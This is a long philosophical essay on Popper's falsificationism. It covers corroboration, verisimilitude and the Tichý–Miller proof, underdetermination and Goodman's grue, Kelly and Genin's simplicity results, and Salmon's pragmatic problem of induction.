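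Popper's formula is also hard to apply in practice. In *A Problem for Popper*, Rowbottom points out that Popper doesn't make clear how anyone could know or calculate the logical probabilities in it. They are easy to work out with ten boxes, but nobody can calculate how probable it was in 1919, given everything physicists took for granted, that starlight would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds. Popper himself says that pure logic can't fix such numbers. Physicists could still agree that the result was surprising without Einstein's theory, and that judgement is enough for the verbal report.

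### Three kinds of acceptability

Suppose that a theory has a good report. Lakatos distinguished three kinds of acceptability in 1968, which help to separate what people might mean by accepting it:

1. A theory is acceptable if it is bold, which means that it has more content than its predecessor and predicts something new. People can judge this before any test. To accept the theory in this sense is to think it worth testing.
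2. It is acceptable if some of its new predictions have also succeeded. This is a judgement about how its tests have gone.
3. It is acceptable if people can rely on it in future.

Einstein's theory was bold in 1915, and it passed a new test during the 1919 eclipse. Engineers who use it today to correct the clocks on navigation satellites also treat it as reliable. A report of past tests can't by itself establish that they are right to rely on it.

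Popper's use of "accept" is closest to the first sense. He writes that scientists tentatively accept a theory only in that they select it as worthy of further criticism and the severest tests they can design. This differs from ordinary use, in which we don't show that we accept a claim by questioning it harder. But Popper also says that the degree of corroboration measures how rational it is to accept a guess tentatively after thorough tests, so past results count too.

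### Should anyone believe it?

Alan Musgrave, who came from Popper's circle, thinks that this leaves something out. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on critical rationalism explains, he agrees with Popper that no evidence justifies a theory. But he thinks evidence can justify a person in believing it, provided that it comes from attempts to refute the theory. The argument goes like this:

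- It is reasonable to believe the theory that has best withstood criticism.
- Einstein's theory has withstood criticism better than its rivals.
- So it is reasonable to believe Einstein's theory.

This is a valid deduction, and "Einstein's theory is true" doesn't appear in it. Musgrave can therefore say that he hasn't inferred a law from observations. The weak point is the first premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it isn't clear why justifying beliefs should be any easier than justifying theories. If Musgrave says that theories which withstand criticism are usually true, he needs induction to show it. Otherwise, he has to explain why it is reasonable to believe such a theory rather than just keep testing it.

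Popper was inconsistent about what it means to accept the surviving theory. In the 1950s he allowed that corroboration could measure how rational a belief is in the light of tests, but denied that it measured how rational it is to believe the theory is true. In 1972 he wrote that believing or trusting a theory is always irrational, though it may be important for action.

David Miller, another philosopher who worked with Popper, holds that there are reasons to reject a theory but never reasons in favour of one, and that the most we can ask about a proposed theory is "Why not?" Deutsch cites him for the related claim that nobody accepts a theory in any sense beyond conjecturing it. On this view, Einstein's theory was as much a conjecture after the eclipse of 1919 as it had been in 1915.

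The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Miller's view lets people declare any unrefuted theory true, including a minimal version of astrology. It adds that a theory's explanatory power can be a good reason to prefer it, even if it doesn't make the theory more probable. The astrology objection is weaker against Deutsch, who would reject astrology as a bad explanation without waiting for a refutation. The disagreement is also partly about words, since Miller is talking about reasons to think a theory is true, while his critics are talking about reasons to choose it over another.

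Deutsch still has to account for Popper's rule against dropping a tested theory. If passing a test does nothing to a theory, it is hard to see why scientists should treat it differently afterwards. He could answer that the test changes what a rival has to explain. Since 1919, anyone who wants to replace Einstein's theory has had to explain the bending of starlight as well as Mercury's orbit. Each such result makes the theory harder to replace, without giving any reason to think it true. This accounts for the rule without adding an act of acceptance, though it makes the theory's position depend entirely on the lack of a good rival.

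### Closer to the truth

That position would still be of little interest if scientists had no reason to care which theory survives. Popper's first reason for preferring Einstein's theory to Newton's is that Einstein's may be true. Deutsch presumes that both are false, and if he is right, this reason doesn't help. In that case, physicists replaced one false theory with another, and Popper needs to explain how that can be progress.

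Popper held that a false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory, and he called this closeness verisimilitude. In 1934 he had preferred to avoid the word "truth", but he changed his mind after meeting the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages as correspondence with the facts. A statement can be true in this sense even if nobody has proved it. In 1972 Popper wrote that scientists can rationally justify preferring the better corroborated theory, because their critical discussion compares theories for closeness to the truth. He didn't think corroboration measures this closeness, because corroboration changes with new test results while a theory's distance from the truth stays the same.

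Weingartner (2000), in *Can a false theory be nearer to the truth than another false theory?*, gives Popper's definition, which compares everything that follows logically from each theory. Theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if

- all of A's true consequences are also consequences of B, and
- all of B's false consequences are also consequences of A,

and B does better on at least one count, by having a further true consequence or by avoiding one of A's false ones. As Keuth explains, the idea is that the set of all true statements would be the most comprehensive and precise description of the world, and theories come closer to it as they gain true consequences and lose false ones.

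Popper introduced the definition to compare false theories, but it fails completely for them. It works well for true theories. "There are eight planets" is closer to the truth than "There are more than five planets", because it implies everything that the vaguer statement does and more.

### The Tichý–Miller proof

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently published proofs that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another by Popper's definition. *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude* (Smith 1984) also credits John Harris with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* and Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024) set out the two halves of the proof.

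Suppose that B is false but closer to the truth than A. Since B is false, it has at least one false consequence, *f*. B must also do better than A in one of two ways.

1. **B has a true consequence, *t*, that A lacks.** Then B implies "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. A doesn't imply "*t* and *f*", because it would then imply *t*. So B has a false consequence that A lacks, which the definition forbids.
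2. **A has a false consequence, *g*, that B lacks.** The statement "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because logicians count a conditional as true when its first part is false. A implies it, because A implies *g*. B doesn't imply it, because B implies *f*, and together they would give *g*. So A has a true consequence that B lacks, which the definition also forbids.

Both cases are impossible, so B can't be closer to the truth unless it is true.

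Popper's definition of closeness to the truth fits badly with what scientists say, as Mercury's orbit shows. Newton's theory explained none of the orbit's extra shift of 43 arcseconds a century, and Einstein's *Entwurf* theory explained 18. Anyone would call 18 the better answer. But by Popper's definition neither answer is closer to the truth, because 18 implies both a truth and a falsehood that Newton's answer doesn't. The truth is that the figure is more than 10, and the falsehood is that it is between 10 and 20.

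Deutsch has a similar problem. He says a good explanation may be less true than a bad one, in the sense that its true assertions are only some of the bad one's, while its false assertions include all of the bad one's and more. If a theory asserts everything that follows from it, the proof shows that this can happen only when the bad explanation is completely true. Deutsch could reply that an explanation asserts only some of its consequences, but he would then have to specify which ones.

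Popper accepted that his definition had failed, but he thought that people could go on using the idea without a formal definition, as they do with many other ideas. That is reasonable in simple cases, since nobody needs a definition to see that 18 is closer to 43 than 0 is. Intuition is harder to rely on when one theory does better on some questions and worse on others.

### Counting mistakes

Later definitions avoid the proof by no longer comparing all the consequences. Tichý and others, including Risto Hilpinen, Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto, developed ways to measure how much the situation a theory describes resembles the actual one. The simplest way is to choose some basic features and count the theory's mistakes about them.

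Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is for cold, dry and still weather, and forecast B is for cold, rainy and windy weather. A has three errors and B has one, so B is closer to the truth. Popper's definition couldn't rank them, because both are false.

Miller objected that the ranking depends on the language. Raclavský (2014) also reports this objection in *Derivation Systems and Verisimilitude*. Miller imagined people who call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. With "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", they can describe any weather that we can describe with "hot", "rainy" and "windy".

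| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast A | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast B | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In their language, forecast A makes one mistake and forecast B makes three, so the ranking reverses even though the weather and the forecasts are the same.

One natural reply is that rain and wind are real features of the weather, while "Minnesotan" is an artificial mixture. This is surely right about the weather, since people know a good deal about how rain and wind arise. But physicists have often changed their minds about which quantities are basic. Relativity, for example, replaced separate measures of space and time with a combined one. A definition that relies on the right list of features therefore relies on a theory of what the world is made of, and that theory is another conjecture.

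Some comparisons don't depend on such a list. For Mercury's extra motion, 18 lies between 0 and 43, so 18 is closer to 43 than 0 is on any scale that keeps the numbers in order. This fits Popper's later view that scientists should compare theories that address the same problems. But the comparison covers only that question, and scientists can make it only because they already accept 43 as the right answer. They have no accepted answer to measure from on questions that nobody has tested yet. The claim that the better corroborated theory is also closer to the truth on those questions is therefore a guess that goes beyond the test results.

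## Can criticism choose among endless unrefuted theories?

Any set of test results fits infinitely many theories that disagree about everything else. Popper lets people invent theories however they like, and he holds that results can eliminate theories but never support them. His critics conclude that infinitely many theories will always survive testing, and that he has no good reason to choose one of them over the others.

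### Curves that fit every point

Suppose that three measurements give the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line *y* = *x* passes through all of them. So does

*y* = *x* + *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

for every value of *k*, because one of the brackets is zero at each point. At *x* = 4 the brackets multiply to 6, so the formula predicts 4 + 6*k*:

| *k* | Prediction at *x* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
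| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 |
| −1 | −2 |
| 16 | 100 |

Setting *k* = (*N* − 4)/6 makes the prediction equal any chosen number *N*. In *Rational Prediction*, the American philosopher Wesley Salmon (1981) concludes more generally that people who could choose freely among unrefuted generalisations "could predict anything whatever".

If the fourth measurement gives exactly 4, it refutes every curve for which *k* is not 0, which is infinitely many theories. But a critic can then add the factor (*x* − 4). The new curves all pass through the four known points and predict 5 + 24*k* at *x* = 5. After *n* points on the line, the next family predicts *n* + 1 + *n*!*k* at the next whole number, so the critic can always construct more rivals.

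Real measurements are inexact, so the fourth measurement doesn't even rule out the whole first family. If the reading of 4 could be wrong by 0.1, *k* can still be anything between about −0.017 and 0.017. A curve with *k* = 0.016 passes this test, yet it predicts about 18 at *x* = 10, where the line predicts 10.

Popper's count of adjustable constants seems to favour the line, since a straight line has two and a general cubic curve has four. But the critic can fix *k* at 1 and propose the family

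*y* = *a* + *bx* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3),

which also has only two. Two points determine *a* and *b*, a third can refute the family, and it passes that test on the same three points as the line does. One could object that the formula treats 1, 2 and 3 as special only because someone happened to measure there. That is a fair criticism, but counting constants doesn't capture it.

### Grue emeralds and patched gravity

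The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same difficulty with words instead of curves. Choose a date, such as 1 January 2100. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have therefore passed exactly the same tests, but they disagree about the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2100. (No emerald has to change colour for the second statement to be true.)

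Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as an artificial word with a date hidden in it. He defined "bleen" to apply to blue things examined before the date and to green things otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would say that "green" contains the hidden date, because it means grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards. The curves can be redescribed in the same way. If *z* stands for *y* − (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), the wavy curve with *k* = 1 becomes the straight line *z* = *x*.

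In *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, Maxwell (2005) applies the point to physics. In one theory he describes, everything obeys Newton's laws until the first second of 2100, when gravity starts to weaken with the cube of the distance. In another, everything obeys Newton's laws except 1,000-ton gold spheres, which repel one another when they are close together in empty space. Nobody has tested this by putting two such spheres in space. Experimenters have tested Newton's theory in only a tiny fraction of the situations it covers, so a critic can always pick an untested situation and change the law there.

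Patched theories can even do better than the original by the rules in Popper's *Logic*. Those rules favour a new theory that keeps the old one's successes, gets right what the old one got wrong, and makes further predictions that turn out to be correct. In 1890, when Mercury's orbit already contradicted Newton's theory, Maurice Lévy altered Newton's law by mixing two formulas modelled on laws that Wilhelm Weber and Bernhard Riemann had proposed for electricity. His theory kept Newton's successes, gave the right orbit for Mercury, and made new predictions about similar systems that nobody had yet observed. According to Maxwell, no one took it seriously, including Lévy. Adding an unrelated law that happens to be true can also give a patched theory successful new predictions.

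### Do unproposed theories compete?

David Miller answers that theories compete only if someone has proposed them as solutions to a problem. Curves that nobody has proposed therefore don't need to be refuted. If someone proposes the curve with *k* = 1, a measurement at *x* = 4 will decide between its prediction of 10 and the rival prediction of 4. If the result is 4, that curve is refuted, and the next measurement will test the next curve someone proposes. On this view, scientists never have to deal with more than a few rivals at a time.

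This works well for curves that will soon conflict with the line. It works less well for grue emeralds and for gravity that changes in 2100, because Goodman and Maxwell have proposed these theories in print and no test before 2100 can distinguish them from the ordinary ones. Miller could reply that neither philosopher was serious, but that would judge the theories by what their proposers were thinking, which Popper's separation of inventing from judging was meant to prevent.

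A better reply is that these theories solve no problem. *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) describes Popper's rule for revising a theory that conflicts with observation. A revision is acceptable only if it solves some problem besides removing the conflict, and ideally it also makes new predictions that survive testing. Revising the law of gravity so that it changes in 2100 removes no conflict and solves no other problem, so it fails. Lévy's law removes the conflict over Mercury but doesn't obviously solve anything else. However, someone can get round the rule by combining Lévy's law with a new and true law about magnets, since the combination solves a second problem. To reject the combination, a critic has to insist that a single idea should solve both problems.

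Popper's followers can also say that patched theories aren't worth testing. The gold spheres are a good example, because the general idea that gravity acts differently on different materials is respectable. In 1986 the physicist Ephraim Fischbach and his colleagues thought old measurements showed signs of a weak force that depends on what bodies are made of. Other physicists took this seriously enough to run many experiments, which didn't find the force. But no measurement suggests an exception for gold spheres of 1,000 tons rather than for silver ones or ones of 1,001 tons, and a test that refuted the exception for gold would leave all the others unrefuted. This is a good reason not to spend money on the test, but not a reason to think that the spheres would attract each other.

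### Formulas and explanations

Deutsch thinks the objection confuses formulas with explanations. He agrees that infinitely many formulas fit any data, but says this doesn't overwhelm science with theories, because "good explanations are hard to come by".

To see what difference this makes, let *x* be the number of equal weights hanging from a spring and *y* the distance in centimetres that it stretches. The curve with *k* = 1 says that a fourth weight will stretch the spring to 10 centimetres. It also gives −6 at *x* = 0, so a spring with nothing on it would be 6 centimetres shorter than its own unstretched length, which is absurd. The critic can repair this by using

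*y* = *x* + *kx*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3).

Knowing what the numbers refer to therefore eliminates many formulas that the three points allowed, but it still leaves infinitely many.

None of them explains why the fourth weight should be different. The suggestion that the metal gives way under the fourth weight does explain it, and people can test the suggestion further by checking that the spring doesn't return to its original length when they take the weights off. Few rivals are of this kind. Deutsch adds that a prediction with no explanation couldn't be tested, since experimenters need to know which other conditions might disturb the result. They couldn't tell from the bare formula whether the spring's temperature matters.

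A critic can patch explanations too, for example by saying that curved spacetime makes things fall until 2100 and something else does so afterwards. Deutsch would call this a bad explanation, because nothing in it accounts for the change and the date could just as easily be 2101. So good explanations are scarce partly because his standard excludes patched ones. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) raises this difficulty about a similar claim by the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, that there is often at most one theory that fits the data and isn't crazy. The paper asks how many ad hoc assumptions make a theory crazy, and gives the example of rivals to Einstein's theory of gravitation that have adjustable constants but aren't crazy.

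The theory of Brans and Dicke is one of these. If its constant is set to a million, its prediction for how much the Sun bends starlight is within a millionth of an arcsecond of Einstein's, far too close for astronomers to tell the two apart. Deutsch can still prefer Einstein's theory because it has no such constant to adjust. But he says that no method can guarantee truer theories, even with some probability, so this preference doesn't show that Einstein's theory is more likely to be true.

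Another proposal is to compare how concisely theories' assumptions can be stated. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that scientific controversies mostly end in agreement because the difference in complexity between rivals becomes clearer as evidence accumulates. This is true of the curves. Each time a measurement lands on the line, the critic has to add another factor to the rival formula, which contains *x*²⁰ after twenty points. But the grue hypothesis doesn't get any longer as miners find more green emeralds, because it needs only a single exception in 2100, however many they find before then.

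### Maxwell's hidden assumption

On all of these replies, we end up rejecting theories that are arbitrary or that join unrelated claims. Popper does this openly by requiring a unifying idea. Maxwell argues that anyone who always rejects disunified theories, however well they do in experiments, is assuming that the universe is such that no disunified theory is true. He compares this to physicists accepting only theories on which everything is made of atoms. If they kept doing so even when field theories did much better, they would obviously be assuming that everything is made of atoms, whether they admitted it or not.

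This leaves Popper with a dilemma. If unity is a condition for accepting a theory, then science contains an untestable assumption about the universe, which Popper's own criterion excludes from science. If unity is only a hint for inventing theories, it can't rule out Lévy's theory or the gold spheres.

The comparison with atoms fits only if scientists would reject disunified theories whatever happened. Suppose that gravity starts to follow a different law in 2100. Newton's and Einstein's theories would then fail reproducibly all over the world, and Popper's rules would require physicists to treat them as falsified. Physicists would look for an explanation, but they would have to admit that the change had occurred. So a Popperian need not protect the preference for unity from experiments for ever. Until 2100, though, physicists prefer the unpatched law without any test that favours it, and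 Maxwell is right that they are assuming something about what will happen then.

Popper could admit the assumption as another conjecture. He came to think that people can criticise untestable theories rationally by asking whether they help to solve a problem. Maxwell doesn't claim to justify the assumption either, but only wants scientists to state it so that they can improve it. He arranges such assumptions in a hierarchy. The top one is that the universe allows us to learn enough about our surroundings to live, which we can safely accept because we could learn nothing if it were false. The lower ones are that the universe is comprehensible, that it has a unified physical structure, and that it consists of some particular kind of thing, such as fields. The assumptions become more specific and more likely to need revision further down the hierarchy.

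Maxwell sees that the original problem comes back at this level. For any assumption that has guided a successful series of theories, someone can invent a crackpot assumption and a matching series of theories that are just as successful. The claim at the top is too weak to exclude them, and any claim strong enough to do so could be false without making knowledge impossible. He responds by conjecturing that there is some fruitful thesis about the universe that people can discover without picking arbitrarily from infinitely many similar ones. Much the same complaint applies here as with the gold spheres and silver spheres. Maxwell has usefully made the preference explicit, but he has given no reason to think that the universe conforms to it.

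### What if every candidate is false?

Too many theories may survive criticism, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out a different problem in 1989. The truth may not be among the theories anyone has thought of, in which case the winner is only the best of a bad lot. Duhem had made a similar point about theories of light. Van Fraassen used his point against people who infer that the best available explanation is true or probably true. He added that countless theories nobody has formulated must fit the evidence as well as our best one, and that most of them must be false because they contradict one another. If we know nothing special about our own theory, we should therefore regard it as improbable. Popper can accept this conclusion, since he already gives universal theories a probability of zero.

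P. Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, used history to support the worry in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parents' features to their offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from hereditary material passed down the family line. Physics has similar cases. In 1850 nobody had thought of general relativity, although it fitted what astronomers then knew about the planets at least as well as Newton's theory.

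Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing good alternatives too. This is an induction from past failures, so Popper can't use it as it stands. But he can use the same failures as counterexamples to the general claim that when scientists have eliminated all the rivals they know of, the remaining theory is true.

Scientists can grant all this and still compare the theories they have. Einstein's theory has done better than Newton's whether or not an unknown theory would do better than both. Granting it also gives scientists more reason to invent rivals than they would have if they regarded the surviving theory as established.

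However, it weakens Popper's first reason for preferring a survivor, which was that the survivor may be true. That is a very weak reason if the true theory is usually one that nobody has thought of. Musgrave's claim that it is reasonable to believe the theory that has best withstood criticism is weakened more, because withstanding criticism better than a set of bad theories is little reason to believe a theory. Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, says that Popper's account raises the alarming possibility that science is just "an aimless series of bold mistakes".

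Unconceived alternatives make scientists' refutations less secure, as well as the theory that survives them. In 1840, an astronomer who hadn't thought of the auxiliary hypothesis that an eighth planet existed could have compared Newton's law with a slightly altered one and decided that the orbit of Uranus counted against Newton's.

### Does "unrefuted" mean "equally good"?

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that people inferred far too much from underdetermination. In "Demystifying Underdetermination" (1990), he agreed that logic and any finite body of evidence leave infinitely many theories standing. People often confuse this with the claim that all these theories are equally rational to accept, which doesn't follow, because there are other rules for choosing theories besides not contradicting the evidence. Someone can consistently maintain that the Earth is flat by calling every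 photograph from space a forgery, but that doesn't make the belief as reasonable as saying the Earth is round. To show that the two are equally reasonable, a sceptic would have to examine the rules people could use and show that none of them favours the round Earth.

Laudan's argument puts the burden of proof in the right place, and it helps Popper, whose rules also go beyond consistency. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular set of rules is enough to choose between rival theories. Popper's rules about content and severe tests can't separate green from grue before 2100, since both hypotheses have faced the same tests.

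The rules also need a defence. Laudan treated a rule of method as a claim that following it serves some aim, and wanted to check such claims against the history of science. Such a check is an induction from the rule's past successes, so Popper can't rely on it. The aim also raises a difficulty. In earlier work Laudan had measured progress by the number of important problems solved minus the number of anomalies created, and said he didn't believe this measure had any direct connection with truth. Genin objects that Laudan never explained how to count problems, and that a definition of progress isn't worth giving up truth for.

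### Changing one's mind as little as possible

According to Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, people who do want truth must also explain, without arguing in a circle, how a preference for simple theories is connected with truth. Kevin Kelly and Konstantin Genin offer an answer that doesn't assume nature is simple. They ask which methods are sure to reach the truth eventually, and which of these do so with the fewest unnecessary changes of mind.

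The emeralds show how this works. Suppose people examine them one at a time, and that either all of them are green or all of them are blue from some point on. The table gives the number of times that three rules would make someone change their mind, starting after the first green emerald:

| Rule | All green | Blue from the third on | Blue from the fifth on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect green until a blue one turns up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
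| Expect blue from the third on, and if that fails, expect green | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Always expect blue from the next one on | Never settles | 1 | 3 |

People who follow the second rule may be lucky, but they may also have to change their minds twice. The first rule never requires more than one change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) reports a proof by Oliver Schulte that, in this problem, minimizing the maximum number of changes requires never predicting a switch to blue while all the emeralds seen so far are green. This result doesn't depend on language, because someone who speaks of "grue" and "bleen" would count the same number of changes.

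Which hypothesis is better to start with depends on which possibilities people allow. Suppose they know that there are only three: newly examined emeralds will stay green for ever, turn blue for good in 2100, or turn blue in 2100 and go back to green at some later date. Someone who begins by expecting green may have to switch to "blue for good" in 2100 and switch again when green emeralds return. Someone who begins by expecting "blue for good" will need at most one change, so this grue hypothesis is the better one to start with. These possibilities are contrived, but the proof cannot show that, and a person who rules them out is relying on something else.

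Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, prove a more general result about a particularly bad kind of change, in which people drop an answer and later have to return to it. They call one theory simpler than another if the two contradict each other and the second will never be refuted if the first is true. Genin's *Research Statement* describes this as underdetermination, meaning that all information compatible with the simpler answer is also compatible with the other. With inexact measurements, "*k* is 0" is simpler than "*k* is not 0", because any readings that fit the line also fit a curve with a small enough *k*. "*k* is 0" is also more falsifiable, since precise readings could refute it but none could refute "*k* is not 0".

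Now suppose that the readings fit the line and someone conjectures that *k* is not 0:

1. If *k* really is 0, a method that is sure to reach the truth must switch to "*k* is 0" after enough readings.
2. The readings at that point would be the same if *k* were tiny but not 0.
3. If *k* is in fact tiny, more precise readings will later refute "*k* is 0", and the person will have to go back to the original conjecture.

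This person had the true answer, gave it up for a false one and then had to return to it. Someone who started with "*k* is 0" would have changed their mind once. Genin and Kelly prove that any method that reaches the truth without dropping it and coming back must always conjecture one of the simplest answers that fit the information. The damage in step 3 occurs only when the truth is complex, so the argument gives a reason to start with simple theories even in a complicated world. According to a related result, people must wait for more information before choosing between equally simple answers.

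This gives Popper some of what Maxwell said in 1972 that he lacked, a reason to think that preferring falsifiable theories serves an aim of science better than other policies do. But it doesn't vindicate everything he recommends. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations can refute either hypothesis, so someone who adopts the first and keeps it until it is refuted will keep it for ever, even if every swan from now on is black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a better rule, which is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are of the other colour. Someone who follows this rule is sure to settle on the right answer eventually.

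A rule against returning to an abandoned theory doesn't rule out grue hypotheses either. Someone could try ten false grue hypotheses one after another and then settle on green, without ever giving up a true theory. Only the stronger demand for as few changes as possible of any kind rules this out, and it is harder to say why changing from one false theory to another should matter so much.

Another objection was that the proofs assume experiments can refute theories outright, which statistical data rarely do. Genin extended the approach to statistics, where the problem to avoid is a method becoming less likely to give the true answer as the sample grows. For example, a method might have a 90% chance of detecting that a vaccine works in a trial with 1,000 patients, but only an 80% chance in a trial with 1,500. Genin shows that in many problems statisticians can keep such drops as small as they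 like, and that doing so again requires preferring simpler theories.

All these results assume that the truth is among the possibilities we are considering, so they don't remove the worry about a bad lot. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) says the same of its own theorem about when people can eventually avoid all errors of prediction, and calls the choice of which possibilities to admit "a separate epistemic commitment". In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) points out that the results also don't help with theories that agree about every possible observation. His main complaint is that the results give no reason for confidence in what the simplest theory predicts. Someone who expects green emeralds has chosen the policy with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case, but may have to make that one change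 at the next emerald.

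## Is it rational to act on the best-tested theory?

Popper called the question of which theory to act on, and why, the pragmatic problem of induction. A wrong prediction can do more harm when people act on it. Someone who wrongly expects the next emerald to be green only has to change their mind, but an engineer who makes a wrong prediction about a bridge may kill people.

Suppose an engineer has a wooden beam that measures 10 centimetres by 30, and tomorrow it has to hold up a machine weighing 6 tonnes. The beam can stand on its narrow edge or lie flat. According to a rule that goes back to Galileo, the load *W* that breaks a rectangular beam is proportional to its breadth *b* times the square of its depth *d*:

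*W* = *kbd*².

Let *k* be 0.001 for this wood and this span, with lengths in centimetres and loads in tonnes. The beam will hold 0.001 × 10 × 30² = 9 tonnes on edge, but only 0.001 × 30 × 10² = 3 tonnes lying flat, so the engineer should stand it on edge.

A rival formula gives the same results until midnight tonight. After that, the breaking load is

*W* = *kb*²*d*.

According to this midnight formula, tomorrow the beam will hold 3 tonnes on edge and 9 tonnes flat, so an engineer who relied on it would lay the beam flat. Every past test of a beam fits both formulas equally well, and nobody can test the difference between them before midnight.

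### Salmon's dilemma

Salmon first put his challenge to Popper at a London conference in 1965, and returned to it in "Rational Prediction". It runs as follows:

1. Nothing about tomorrow follows from reports of past tests alone.
2. To predict what the beam will do, the engineer has to combine facts about the beam with a general formula.
3. Past tests rule out some formulas, but infinitely many remain, and their predictions conflict.
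4. A rational prediction therefore requires a rational choice among the unrefuted formulas. Popper makes this choice by corroboration.
5. Either a formula's corroboration indicates something about how it will perform tomorrow, or it doesn't.
6. If it does, the engineer is using past performance as a ground for a claim about the future, which is induction.
7. If it doesn't, it gives the engineer no reason to prefer one formula's prediction to the other's.

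Both formulas have passed the same tests, but Popper still has a reason to call the standard one better corroborated. His report on a theory also covers how well it solves its problems, and the rival's change at midnight solves none. Salmon's dilemma arises even if Popper is right to rank the standard formula first.

Salmon asks only for some reason, however weak, to expect that the beam will hold. He is willing to leave aside whether corroboration is the right guide for theoretical scientists, who can learn a great deal from a false prediction. The engineer needs a true prediction, so a good reason to test a formula may not be a reason to use it for building.

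The problem arises outside engineering too. Salmon mentions the physicists who built the first atomic pile in Chicago and had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction. He also mentions cosmologists who want to know, purely out of curiosity, whether the universe will end in a collapse.

### Popper's two answers

Popper distinguishes relying on a theory from preferring one. He argues that we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that a theory is true or reliable. We should still prefer the best-tested theory, he says, because it appears to be the best so far in the light of critical discussion, and he knows of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

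Popper thus accepts the second side of the dilemma but denies that Salmon's conclusion follows from it. In his autobiography he writes that corroboration "could not be used to predict future performance", but he also calls it "a rational guide to practice". In a passage quoted in *Machine Guessing* (Miller, 2018), he even says that there can be no good reasons for expecting a theory to be a successful choice in practice. So he would tell the engineer to stand the beam on edge, but add that there is no good reason to expect it to hold.

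Salmon replies that there could be "nothing more rational" than critical discussion even if every method were equally irrational. If Hume's sceptic is right, people could use the same words to defend the predictions in Chinese fortune cookies. Popper has to show that critical discussion is a better source of predictions than the cookies, not just no worse.

Popper also tried moving the question from theories to decisions. Rational people want their proposals to survive criticism, and critics will use the best-tested theories, so a proposal that ignores those theories will fail. To explain why critics should use these theories rather than, say, phrenology, Popper argues that it is rational to adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. Salmon objects that Popper is defending his rules with the same rules that Salmon is criticising. A simpler objection is that a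 method's success in withstanding criticism is another fact about the past.

In 1968 John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, published a reply to Salmon that Popper endorsed. Watkins accepts that practical choices depend on costs and benefits as well as on predictions. He sets these aside by imagining a case in which they are equal for both hypotheses, as they are with the beam, because turning it over costs nothing and a collapse would be equally bad either way. The engineer also can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing would be a choice too. Watkins says it is then rational to choose the better corroborated hypothesis, because the agent "has nothing else to go on".

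Salmon points out that this is false. The engineer could flip a coin, take the formula that comes first in alphabetical order, or take the one with fewer characters. Counting characters would also favour the standard formula, but nobody would see that as a reason to trust it. Watkins presumably meant that there is no other *rational* basis. But this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what Salmon wants him to show, and it wouldn't follow from all the other methods being irrational.

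Popper complained that Salmon had confused theories, which have "predictive import", with statements about their corroboration, which have none. Salmon replies that something without predictive content can still have predictive import. The notice "No smoking, please" predicts nothing, but it may well affect whether people smoke. Similarly, the instruction "Act on the better corroborated formula" determines whether the engineer expects the beam to hold on edge or flat, though it too predicts nothing. Anyone who gives this instruction should explain to the engineer why following it is a better way to keep the machine up than following the opposite one.

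### A whiff of inductivism

In a 1974 essay, Lakatos asked Popper to concede a "whiff of inductivism", the conjecture that theories which do well by Popper's rules tend to be closer to the truth. Lakatos didn't think that anyone could prove this, but he argued that without it, science is only a game, and success in it has no connection with learning about the world.

In the same volume, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that practice needs support from evidence. Using a law is a kind of test, as when the engineer puts the machine on the beam. If calling a law well corroborated means only that it has passed its tests so far, without suggesting that it is likely to pass the next ones, then scientists could never tell anyone that a law is safe to use. Putnam thought this would make science unimportant.

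Popper refused to adopt an inductive principle, but he admitted in a note that there might be a whiff of inductivism in his assumption that reality is in some respects similar to what science tells us.

Elie Zahar, a philosopher close to Lakatos, later argued that theoretical scientists can do without an inductive principle but engineers can't. In a passage quoted in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, he writes that in technology "the notion of reliability remains unavoidable". He proposes a principle that he admits nobody can justify or criticise. Miller retorts that religious fanatics could no doubt suggest principles of their own, which is a fair objection since Zahar's principle is closed to criticism.

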